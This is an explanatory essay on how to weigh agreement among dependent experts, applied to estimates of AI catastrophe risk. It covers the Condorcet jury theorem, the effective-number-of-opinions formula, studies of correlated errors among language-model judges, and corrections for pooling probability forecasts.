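Judging forecasters of AI catastrophe is much harder than judging meteorologists, whose predictions can be checked every day. The forum users who deferred to Ajeya Cotra on timelines were probably responding to the quality of her published reasoning, and perhaps to her reputation among people they already trusted. Careful reasoning is some evidence of accuracy, but her reputation among those people could simply reflect beliefs they already shared. The same applies to people who defer to a famous sceptic's low estimate.

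Coady also conceded that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he illustrated with what economists call information cascades. Suppose people take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three and can see the earlier choices. The first two people follow their own clues and happen to agree. A third person whose clue favours the other answer should still follow them, because two clues outweigh one, and everyone after that should do the same whatever their own clue. The first two choices together give odds of 4 to 1, and the next thousand choices add no evidence, even though everyone has reasoned well.

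### Copying, checking and being persuaded

In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady, arguing that even a belief that rests completely on another person's word can add support, provided the believer depends on that person "autonomously". As Barnett quotes her, this means assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the new belief with what one already believes. Lackey agrees that a parrot, which does none of this, adds nothing, but her explanation is that the parrot is irrational and so not the equal of the other experts.

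Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with three food analysts. Catarina tests a pizza and finds traces of gluten, while Daniel tests it and finds none. Abigail hasn't tested it, but she sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. On Lackey's view, Abigail's agreement counts for three reasons. Her knowledge of food analysis would have stopped her from accepting an implausible result, she has evidence that Catarina is competent, and she takes responsibility for the result by asserting it. The first two reasons pass Goldman's test if Abigail would sometimes have refused to back Catarina when Catarina was wrong. Taking responsibility adds evidence only if it makes Abigail more careful about what she asserts.

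Barnett defends the older view by changing the definition of dependence. On his account, B's belief depends completely on A's if an outsider could be certain in advance that B would reach the same belief if A did, whether or not B thought critically. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad never spoils a right answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises this to 91%. The same answer reached independently by an equally reliable student would have raised it to 96%. But if Chad checks every answer and never changes one, however bad, his agreement adds no evidence.

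Barnett's treatment of a vetted source settles much of the disagreement with Lackey and Coady. Suppose Chad doesn't check Beth's answer but copies it only if he thinks she is good at logic. An observer who doesn't know Chad's opinion of Beth learns it when he copies her, and so has more reason to trust her. An observer who already knows his opinion learns nothing more from the copying. Chad's good opinion of Beth would count just as much if he missed the exam. Lackey and Coady are therefore right that a follower's judgment of the leader is evidence, but an outsider who has already counted that judgment should not also count the follower's agreement.

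How dependent two people are can also vary from one answer to the next. In another version of the example, Beth writes her confidence beside each answer. Chad copies her answer when she writes 0.9, her highest level, and otherwise works out the problem himself. His agreement therefore adds evidence only when her confidence is below 0.9. Similarly, one researcher may adopt another's timelines but form a separate view of the risk, so it is too coarse to say only that the two "are not independent".

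Most members of a camp were probably persuaded by arguments rather than simply copying a number. For such cases, Barnett compares how likely Chad was to accept Beth's argument if it was good with how likely he was to accept it if it was bad. If the two probabilities are the same, perhaps because Beth is very charismatic, Chad's agreement adds little evidence.

A good argument can still lead to a false conclusion, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that Beth's argument is good in 80% of cases where her conclusion is true and 30% of cases where it is false. If Chad accepts 90% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones, his acceptance favors the argument being good by a ratio of 3. But he accepts 78% of her true conclusions and 48% of her false ones, so his acceptance favors the conclusion being true by a ratio of only about 1.6.

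Nobody seems to have measured how often people accept bad arguments about AI risk. Nate Soares's talk at Harvard left most respondents' estimates unchanged, so the audience did not follow him automatically. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how many people would have moved if an equally skilled speaker had argued for a false conclusion. The study did not test this, so an outsider can only guess whether those who became more worried were good judges of arguments or easy to persuade.

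Agreement between two dependent people can also be stronger evidence than agreement between two independent people. Barnett imagines two students who agree on two-thirds of questions and are always right when they do. They disagree on the remaining third, where each is right half the time. Each student is therefore right on five-sixths of questions overall, but they never make the same mistake. The case is extreme, but he thinks milder versions occur among people with complementary skills. Likewise, when a sceptic who habitually looks for flaws in worried colleagues' arguments accepts one, that is stronger evidence than a sympathetic colleague's acceptance.

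### Many believers, one body of evidence

Thomas Kelly argued in 2010 that a few people who reach a belief independently can provide better evidence for it than millions who don't. Alves and Posselt report his example that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in recent decades, and no weaker if they had been much lower. The same is true of any belief that people mostly inherit, including unbelief. The example works because birth rates have nothing to do with whether a doctrine is true. It applies less to people who each examine the evidence and could have rejected the conclusion.

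Barnett's most effective example against Lackey shows that autonomy is not enough to make an additional opinion count. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. A novice should be 50% confident that it is female, because either method could be the one that has failed. The millions are all rational and as accurate as Dawn, and they may have discovered their method separately. They still count as one opinion, because anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest.

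Real people sometimes misapply methods, so more believers can add evidence, up to a point. If each of the millions sometimes misreads a strut, a large majority for "male" makes it nearly certain that the method gives "male" for this chicken. But the novice still can't tell from the majority whether this is one of the 10% of chickens for which the method is wrong.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of 101 people whose shared evidence misleads them on one question in five. If a claim starts at even odds and everyone asked believes it, the first believer multiplies the odds by 1.6, the second by 1.5, the third by 1.3 and the tenth by about 1.001. The combined odds approach but never exceed 4 to 1. The tenth believer was as careful as the first, but by then the only remaining doubt is whether the evidence itself is misleading, and another person reading the same evidence can't resolve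 it.

### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

Those who trust large majorities often cite Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state it, all voters have the same probability p of being right, they decide independently, and the majority wins. With an odd number N of voters and two options, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2,

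where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. If p is below one half, it approaches 0, so a large group of independent but poor judges is almost certain to be wrong. The formula multiplies the voters' individual probabilities, which is legitimate only if their errors are independent. David Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives a simple case in which this fails. Two voters are each right half the time, but A is always right when B is. Both are then right 50% of the time, not the 25% that the assumption implies.

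Many writers, including John Rawls, have worried that parties, newspapers and other opinion leaders make the theorem useless for real electorates. Estlund answers that voters can share an influence and still be independent, and that under some conditions opinion leaders even make a majority more reliable. For example, a voter might always hear the leader's argument before deciding, but accept it 70% of the time when the leader is right and reject it 70% of the time when the leader is wrong. She then has a 70% chance of being right whether or not the leader is, so the theorem's independence condition holds. Her agreement with the leader has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3, the same as that of an equally accurate voter who has never heard of the leader.

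This requires her to reject the leader's errors as reliably as she accepts the leader's correct conclusions. Most followers probably do worse than that, especially if the leader has a good record. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that the theorem can fail because a leader's opinions are reliable. Suppose that 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and a leader is right 80% of the time. If the voters decide independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. If they all copy the leader, each voter's accuracy rises to 80%, but the majority's falls to 80%.

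In a companion to their paper on common causes, described earlier, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and replace Condorcet's conclusion that large crowds are infallible with a more modest theorem, that they are fallible but better than small groups. In the example with shared evidence, one person is right 62% of the time, the majority of a group of three 67%, and the majority of a very large group 80%. Beyond a certain size, adding members has almost no effect, so improving such a group requires better evidence or better training.

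The more dependent of two groups of experts can be the more reliable. Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that comes close to ruling this out, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found that the proof depends on one assumption. Dependent experts agree more often than independent ones. Dellsén assumed that both kinds of group are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true, so all the extra agreement had to fall on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false, the result reverses.

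Wright's criticism is correct. Suppose two experts working apart both accept 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 3. If they start working together and both accept 80% of true claims and still 20% of false ones, the ratio rises to 4. If they instead both accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, it drops to 1.5. They agree more often than before in either case. Wright describes how the ratio can rise when each expert knows enough to rule out some of the alternatives and they can rule out the rest only by talking.

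### Source, argument and conclusion

These cases suggest that an outsider should ask what exactly one believer took from another.

Some people each draw their own conclusion from a common source, such as a data set, a book or a method. Two AI researchers who study the same set of safety tests are in this position, whatever they conclude. Each additional reader makes it less likely that the earlier ones misread the source, but none of them can show whether the source itself is misleading, so the value of one more reader soon approaches zero. Barnett's chicken judges never misread a strut, so a second judge's opinion adds no evidence.

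Wright distinguishes between Iris accepting a hypothesis because Jill accepts it and Iris accepting it after examining Jill's reasoning. In the second case, how much evidence her agreement adds depends on how well she can catch Jill's errors. It may add a great deal if the argument is a mathematical proof that Iris can follow line by line, but it adds less if the argument has a premise that neither of them can test, such as a claim about the goals of AI systems that don't yet exist. Checkers with the same training also tend to miss the same errors, so ten of them add less evidence than ten independent checkers would.

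People who believe a claim only because someone else does are deferring, and their agreement adds no evidence about the claim itself. As Coady argued, it can still be evidence that the person they defer to is competent, if they were free to choose someone else and had some way of telling who was competent. If someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% because a respected colleague does, their estimate is, at most, evidence of that colleague's competence.

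## How many independent opinions a group is worth

Someone who knew what each member of a camp had taken from the others could work out how much evidence each opinion adds. Outsiders almost never know this, so they need a cruder summary. One such summary is the effective number of opinions, which is the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as the group's dependent ones. Computing it requires only the size of the group and the correlation between its members' errors.

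### The error of an average

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. If it is a probability, we express each estimate in log odds and define the true value as the one that a flawless reading of all the available evidence would give. Assume that everyone's errors have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Each pair then has covariance ρσ².

The error of the group's average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

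variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of m independent estimates of the same accuracy has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0 the group is worth n opinions, and with ρ = 1 it is worth one. For values in between, n_eff approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. It has this limit because each person's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more people shrinks the contribution of the private errors toward zero but doesn't reduce the shared error.

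| People | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 59 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the "design effect", which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. A pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one household than from interviewing ten strangers. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for people who consult several experts. They modelled the experts' errors jointly, mainly with a normal distribution, and found that the upper bounds on what a dependent group can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

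Most of the loss of independent opinions happens at low correlations. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 reduces 59 people to 8.7 opinions, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes less than one opinion. An outsider who is sure only that ρ is at least 0.1 therefore knows that no group is worth more than ten opinions. If the outsider thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, 59 people are worth 3.8 opinions, the value at ρ = 0.25. This is far below 30, the midpoint between the effective numbers of 59 and 2. The outsider should average the possible values of ρ rather than the effective numbers because the variance of the average opinion rises linearly with ρ.

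Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called Clemen and Winkler's answer surprising and explained it geometrically. Their explanation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to how widely the data scatter in that direction. A single point can represent two people's estimates, with one on each axis. If the true value were one unit higher, the point would on average move one unit right and one unit up, along the diagonal. Independent errors scatter such points in a round cloud. Positively correlated errors stretch the cloud along the diagonal, because the two people tend to be too high or too low together, and this makes a change in the true value hard to tell from a shared error. With n people, correlation multiplies the variance along the diagonal by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is the denominator of the formula.

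### Real groups, probabilities and votes

No real group has the same correlation between every pair of members, but the formula still holds on average. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) proves that the squared error, averaged over all possible subgroups of a given size, follows the formula exactly when ρ is set to the average covariance divided by the average variance. Using forecasts made between 1968 and 2023 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the paper estimates ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At those values, any number of such economists is worth at most about 1.2 independent opinions on growth and 1.7 on inflation.

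The gains also shrink quickly. Going from k to k + 1 forecasters reduces the squared error by σ²(1 − ρ)/[k(k + 1)], so the eleventh forecaster reduces it only 1.8% as much as the second, whatever ρ is.

Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, described m dependent experts as worth k independent ones, where k is no larger than m. In some cases he could give k exactly, and in others only a lower and an upper bound. Bounds are easy to find for a plain average of equally accurate people. If ten people's pairwise correlations all lie between 0.2 and 0.5, their average is worth between 1.8 and 3.6 independent opinions.

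The same formula applies to the evidence behind probabilities. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, considers experts who start from a common prior, and measures each one's evidence as the distance in log odds between the prior and the stated probability. If the experts are equally accurate and well calibrated, a group has on average n_eff times as much evidence as one expert. In the earlier example, nine independent warnings that each doubled the odds raised a reader's probability from 5% to 96%. At ρ = 0.5, the nine count as 1.8 independent warnings and raise it to about 15%. The 1,171 signatures also no longer produce absurd certainty. If each multiplies the odds by 1.1, together they raise 5% to only 6% at ρ = 0.5, or to 12% at ρ = 0.1.

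Kahn also simulated ten experts forecasting 500 events at each of three correlations, to test a rule that treats experts as independent. The rule did as well as the correct one at ρ = 0, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Overconfidence needs a separate correction in his model, because independent experts can each exaggerate what they know.

For yes-or-no votes, the effective number is a rougher guide. *Odds Law* (2026) derives it by matching how much the share of votes varies from question to question. In the earlier group, each member is right 62% of the time and the shared evidence misleads them on one question in five. The correlation between any two members being right is only 0.11, so by this measure the group can be worth up to about nine independent voters. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have a correct majority 77% of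 the time, close to the 80% for a very large group with shared evidence.

If everyone asked in that group believes a claim, the odds in its favour never exceed 4 to 1, which is less than three independent believers would provide. So the group is worth nine independent opinions by one measure, but fewer than three when judged by its unanimous agreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models that judge other models' answers, reports that even a 10–0 verdict from its ten judges contains only 3.51 judges' worth of evidence. That figure could still be too high, depending on how the judges' errors arise.

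### Two camps of different sizes

Suppose 50 people belong to one camp and 10 to another. All 60 are equally accurate, and errors within each camp correlate at 0.5. The larger camp is worth 50/25.5, or about 2.0 independent opinions, and the smaller is worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If the two camps' errors are unrelated, the most accurate pool weights each camp's average by the number of independent opinions it is worth, so the larger camp gets 52% of the weight, compared with 83% if each person had one vote.

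The choice matters when the camps disagree. If the larger camp's average estimate is 30% and the smaller camp's is 3%, averaging in log odds gives 22% with one vote per person and 11% with weighting by effective numbers. The second method also uses the information better, making the 60 people worth 3.8 independent opinions instead of 2.7.

Worried and sceptical researchers read many of the same test results, so their errors are probably at least slightly correlated. A correlation of 0.2 between members of different camps hardly changes the best weights, which become 53% and 47%, but it reduces the worth of the whole group from 3.8 independent opinions to 2.7. Even if both camps grew without limit, together they could not be worth more than 2/(ρ + c) independent opinions, where c is the correlation between the camps. Here that limit is 2.9.

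Adding another 50 members to the camp of 50 would raise its worth from 1.96 independent opinions to 1.98. Adding one outsider who is as accurate as each member, but whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.2, would raise it to 2.36, a gain about twenty times as large. Almost all of the error left in the camp's average is shared by its members. New members would share it too, but an outsider who doesn't share all of it can offset some of it.

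To get that benefit, a reader has to give the one outsider 28% of the weight. An equal vote, one in 51, would raise the group's worth only to 2.01. The larger weight is risky because the calculation assumes the outsider is accurate. Someone who knows nothing about AI may also make errors unrelated to the camp's, simply by guessing. An independent outsider whose errors have ten times the variance of a member's adds 0.1 of an opinion. That is still more than the 50 new members add, but such an outsider should get only about 5% of the weight.

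Choosing whom to consult can involve a trade-off between accuracy and independence. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) studies groups made up of different types of forecaster, whose errors are more correlated within a type than between types. In small groups the more accurate type should be in the majority, but in large groups the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate. For example, suppose one type has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, while another has a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. If everyone consulted must be of the same type, the first type is the better choice for groups of up to three people, and the second gives a more accurate average for groups of four or more.

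Researchers can measure how strongly the errors of language-model judges correlate, because they can compare the verdicts with known answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges from several camps, in this case model families, to check labels for online shopping. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding another version of a model already on the panel helped little, while adding a model from a new family helped more. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a low effective number is not a reason to rely on a single expert.

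### Unequal accuracy and negative weights

If all experts are equally accurate, as assumed so far, and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are best. When accuracy differs, the best weights depend on both accuracy and correlation, and some can be negative.

Let Rosa's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds and Sam's a standard deviation of 2. The weight on Sam that minimises the variance of the pool is

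w_S = (σ_R² − ρσ_Rσ_S) / (σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S),

and Rosa gets the rest. If their errors are independent, Sam gets 20%. At ρ = 0.5 he gets nothing, and at ρ = 0.8 he gets −33%, leaving Rosa with 133%. If Rosa says 20% and Sam says 40%, the pool comes to 15%, which is below both of their estimates.

This counterintuitive result arises because Rosa and Sam tend to err in the same direction, and Sam tends to err further. When his estimate is above hers, the most likely explanation is that something has pushed both estimates up, so a reader should adjust Rosa's figure downwards.

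The same algebra gives nonsense when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, Rosa and Sam would together be worth 13 independent people as accurate as Rosa, so Jacobs's rule that k never exceeds m does not hold under all assumptions. If ρ were exactly 1, Sam's error would always be twice Rosa's, and a reader could calculate the truth from their two answers. Morrison and Schmittlein warned that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives "bizarre results" when one person's errors almost completely determine another's. Nobody knows real experts' correlations precisely enough to use the formula when ρ is this high.

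Even at ordinary correlations, the weights that are best in theory have often done badly in practice. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, pooled four econometric models' forecasts of US output from 1971 to 1982, estimating the weights from the models' errors over the preceding 20 quarters. A simple average beat the estimated weights in seven of eight cases, which covered two measures of output at four time horizons each. In one case the weighted forecast's squared error was 60% larger than the simple average's. When correlations are high, small changes in the estimates produce large changes in the weights. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* likewise attributes the poor record of such methods to this instability.

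Forecasters often deal with negative weights by setting them to zero. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) trace negative weights to high positive correlations, and they think setting them to zero has merits but is not optimal. The case for doing so is much stronger for AI catastrophe, because without a record of errors a reader cannot know that Sam exaggerates Rosa's mistakes. A negative weight would then just penalize an opinion for being extreme.

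Clemen and Winkler also tried weighting each model by its accuracy and ignoring the correlations, which did about as well as the simple average. So a reader can often ignore correlations when setting weights within a camp, as long as they account for them when deciding how confident to be in the result.

### Estimating ρ without a record of errors

All of these numbers depend on ρ, which cannot be measured for AI catastrophe because nobody can score the experts' errors. The spread of the opinions isn't enough to estimate ρ either. Their variance is on average (1 − ρ)σ², so small, independent errors can produce the same spread as large, mostly shared ones.

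Suppose 59 people give estimates centred on 20%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds. If their errors are independent, the 95% range for the right figure runs from 16% to 24%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it runs from 3% to 64%, and at 0.8 it runs from 0.5% to 93%. The 59 answers would look the same in each case. In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba warns businesses that when forecasters' errors are correlated, closely clustered forecasts suggest less uncertainty than there is. In the stock-ordering problem he and his colleagues studied, allowing for correlation raised expected profits by more than 20% in some cases.

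*Decision System Engineering* (2026), which analyses committees that evaluate candidates, separates a bias common to all evaluators from the parts of their errors that vary. Averaging doesn't reduce the common bias, and a correlation measured around each person's average error doesn't include it. A group could therefore have a low ρ and an effective number of ten even if every member makes the same serious mistake on every question.

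**Errors on past questions.** The most direct substitute is to measure ρ on questions that have already resolved, as Diebold and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of data. Even with more than 50 years of quarterly forecasts, they estimated ρ for next-quarter inflation at 0.58 with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be 0.45 or 0.7. Forecasters of AI progress have far shorter records.

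Past errors can also make people look more dependent than they are. Almost all economists who forecast 2020 growth in late 2019 were wrong because of the pandemic, and they would have been wrong together even if they had never read one another's work. Some of the correlation in any forecasting record comes from unforeseeable events like this, and it doesn't show that the forecasters copied one another or shared a faulty argument. Correlations on short-range questions may also not hold for questions about extinction.

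**Overlap of sources.** When there is no record of experts' past errors, a reader can look at the sources they rely on. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses experts who are dependent because they share information. In the simplest version, two people each estimate a quantity from ten equally informative observations, five of which they have in common. Their errors then correlate at 0.5, the share of the evidence that overlaps. By analogy, a reader could compare the works two experts cite and treat the overlap as a first guess at ρ.

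Citations are a poor substitute for observations, though. People cite works that didn't influence them and omit conversations that did. They can also read different sources that contain the same mistake, and Broomell and Budescu's model shows that correlated evidence alone can make experts agree closely. Overlapping citations can also make opinions look more dependent than they are, as when two people read the same paper and one finds its error.

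Tests on language models give mixed evidence on whether a shared background predicts shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a family effect in one data set, but concluded that model family, prompt style and training seed don't simply explain the shared errors. Two of its judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on about 51 items (5%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These results may not apply to people, and many language models learn from much the same text, but they are a reason not to assume that two experts are independent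 because their CVs look different.

**Judgement.** The remaining option is to choose a plausible ρ and see how much the answer depends on it. Clemen and Winkler did something similar in 1986 with a method that started from an assumed correlation of 0.7 between all the models and let the data adjust it. It did about as well as the simple average. Other fields give some idea of what is plausible. Gaba cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts, at which ten managers would be worth 1.6 independent ones.

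People can get somewhat better at judging correlations. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which experience with the variables and training in an assessment method each helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also improve the estimates. But the experimenters could check the answers. An outsider who guesses ρ for the camps in the AI debate has no answers to check against, and can easily settle on 0.8 for the camp they distrust and 0.2 for the one they like. With 50 people in each camp, that choice alone makes the distrusted camp worth 1.2 independent opinions and the other 4.6.

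## How pooled forecasts can be corrected for shared information

The effective number of opinions measures how much evidence a group has, but readers also need a single probability from the group. The usual pooling rules average the members' forecasts, which understates what the group knows when members hold different evidence. The standard correction moves the average closer to 0 or 1, but it moves it too far when members share most of their evidence, as members of the same camp do.

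### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of estimates. The median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds comes from converting each probability to log odds, averaging those, and converting the result back to a probability.

If three people put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 8.5%. If the lowest estimate drops to 0.01%, the mean barely changes (21.7%) and the median stays at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only 2%. When probabilities are small, one very worried person can therefore dominate the mean, and one very confident sceptic can dominate the geometric mean of odds. A reader who picks the rule after seeing the second set of estimates can choose between 2%, 5% and 21.7%.

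### What every average leaves out

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) counts any rule as a mean if its result always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, which includes all three rules above. He gives the example of a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan, another sees only the blood test, and each says the patient is 90% likely to be healthy. Every mean gives 90%, but somebody who saw both results would be more confident. If the patient's chance of being healthy was 80% before the tests, and the tests are conditionally independent given the patient's health, the right answer is about 95%.

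The problem is easiest to see in log odds. Let S be the evidence that everyone shares and eᵢ the private evidence of person i, both measured as log likelihood ratios. If all the pieces are conditionally independent, then

average of the n estimates = prior + S + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

correct answer = prior + S + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

The arithmetic mean of n forecasts counts shared evidence once, as it should, but gives each piece of private evidence only one nth of its proper weight. Satopää shows that this underweighting is the mean's flaw, and that it isn't quite accurate to blame the mean for counting shared information too many times, as people sometimes do.

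Averaging n experts' forecasts gives each private piece of evidence only 1/n of its proper weight. Extremizing compensates by multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 counts the shared evidence twice, which is too much, and gives each private piece a weight of 2/n, which is still too little if there are more than two experts. The best factor balances these two errors, so it depends on how much of the evidence is private.

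Suppose five people start with a prior of 1%, share evidence that triples the odds, and each have independent private evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each person's forecast is 4.3%, so any average is also 4.3%, but the correct answer is 19%. Extremizing the average to reach 19% means multiplying its distance from the prior, in log odds, by 2.1. If each person's private evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.05, everyone's forecast is 3.1% and the correct answer is 3.7%, so the average is nearly right. Applying the factor of 2.1 here would give 10%.

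The direction of the correction depends on the prior. Forecasters often extremize by multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the result away from 50%. A factor of 1.5 turns a pooled estimate of 5% into 1.2%. But if the group started from a prior of 1%, its evidence raised the estimate, and multiplying the distance from the prior in log odds by the same factor gives 11%. Anyone who extremizes low estimates of AI catastrophe away from 50% implicitly assumes that the estimates are low because of evidence against catastrophe.

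Satopää's proof assumes that forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. He extends a version of the proof to forecasters whose estimates vary randomly around the calibrated answer. Neither version covers a group whose members are all too worried or all too complacent, and extremizing would make that shared bias worse.

Even when experts share no evidence, their pooled forecast doesn't always need extremizing. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, compare two ways of pooling two people who each say 10%. One treats each person as having the equivalent of 1,000 separate draws from an urn, 100 of them white, and combines the draws. The chance that the next ball is white is then still about 10%. The other multiplies the two people's odds, which gives about 1%. Combining the draws is right for the urn, because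 more draws only confirm that one ball in ten is white.

Estimates of AI catastrophe probably mix the two cases. Enough evidence might settle whether current training methods can produce controllable systems, so people who hold different evidence on that question should become more confident when they pool it. Whether a particular accident happens at a bad moment may be more a matter of chance, like a draw from an urn.

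### The update for correlated evidence

Readers can correct for dependence directly if they know the prior, the error correlation ρ and each person's likelihood ratio. For n people whose signals are equally accurate and equally correlated,

posterior log odds = prior log odds + [1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)] × (sum of the n log likelihood ratios).

The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose each person sees a noisy signal that averages +μ if the claim is true and −μ if it is false, with normally distributed errors of variance σ². A signal x then has a log likelihood ratio of 2μx/σ². The sum of n signals averages +nμ or −nμ, and its variance is nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], as in the effective-number formula. The log likelihood ratio of the sum is therefore the sum of the individual log likelihood ratios divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

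Suppose ten people start from a shared prior of 1% and each ends up at 5%. Each person's odds have gone from 1 in 99 to 1 in 19, a likelihood ratio of 5.2, which has a natural log of 1.65. The ten log likelihood ratios add up to 16.5. At ρ = 0.5, the reader divides this sum by 5.5 to get 3.0, then adds it to the prior log odds of −4.6 to get −1.6, a probability of 17%. The table also shows the results for a hundred such people, and for ten sceptics whose evidence moved them from 1% down to 0.2%.

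| ρ | Ten people at 5% | A hundred people at 5% | Ten people at 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about one in a billion |
| 0.2 | 79% | 97% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 6% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

Treating the ten people as independent gives a pooled probability of catastrophe near 100%, even though each of them thinks a catastrophe unlikely. As ρ rises, the pooled probability falls towards 5%, but not as far as the prior of 1%, because ten people who share all their evidence still have one person's worth of it. The sceptics' pooled probability likewise rises only as far as 0.2%.

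Dismissing a camp because its members all read the same texts is therefore an overcorrection. Their dependence is a reason to count them as one well-informed person instead of ten. Going below 5% requires some other reason, such as evidence that the camp is biased or that its members overrate their shared argument.

The table also shows that the pooled probability depends heavily on ρ. A reader who sets ρ at 0.2 will put the probability at 79%, while one who sets it at 0.5 but agrees about everything else will put it at 17%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an early treatment of the normal model, likewise found the pooled result quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

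People can make this kind of correction intuitively in some settings. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, 100 online participants watched pairs of flickering stars and judged whether they came from a source on the left or the right. The correct factor for two signals is 1/(1 + ρ), and the experimenters varied ρ from trial to trial without telling the participants. Choices were about equally accurate at every correlation, though response times suggested participants slightly underestimated it. They could see the two stars moving together, but readers of AI risk estimates have nothing comparable to learn from.

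### When members start from different priors

The formula treats the whole difference between the shared prior and a stated estimate as evidence. If ten people say 5% because they have always considered 5% a sensible prior, their estimates reflect no evidence, but a reader who assumes they started at 1% will still assign each of them a likelihood ratio of 5.2.

Experts can give the same estimate even when their evidence points in opposite directions. Suppose Maya began at 0.5% and Leo at 20%, and both now say 5%. Maya's evidence multiplied her odds by 10.5, while Leo's divided his by almost 5. If their evidence is independent, together it multiplies the odds by 2.2, which raises a reader's estimate from 1% to 2.2%. If the same reader wrongly assumed that Maya and Leo also began at 1%, the estimate would rise to 22%.

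Babic and colleagues insist on a common starting point for a similar reason. If two people know nothing about an urn, pooling their opinions shouldn't make the group confident about it. Their model still counts earlier experience as evidence. If two people have drawn balls at two different circuses, they come to a third with different expectations, and the group should count those earlier draws. It should leave out only the assumptions they held before seeing any balls.

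That distinction is hard to apply to AI. One person might start from past technologies and another from displaced species, and each could call their choice of cases a prior or a reading of historical evidence. If it is a prior, the formula does not account for the disagreement, and the reader has to decide which starting point is more reasonable. If it is evidence, the same history was available to everyone, so the reader should count it once.

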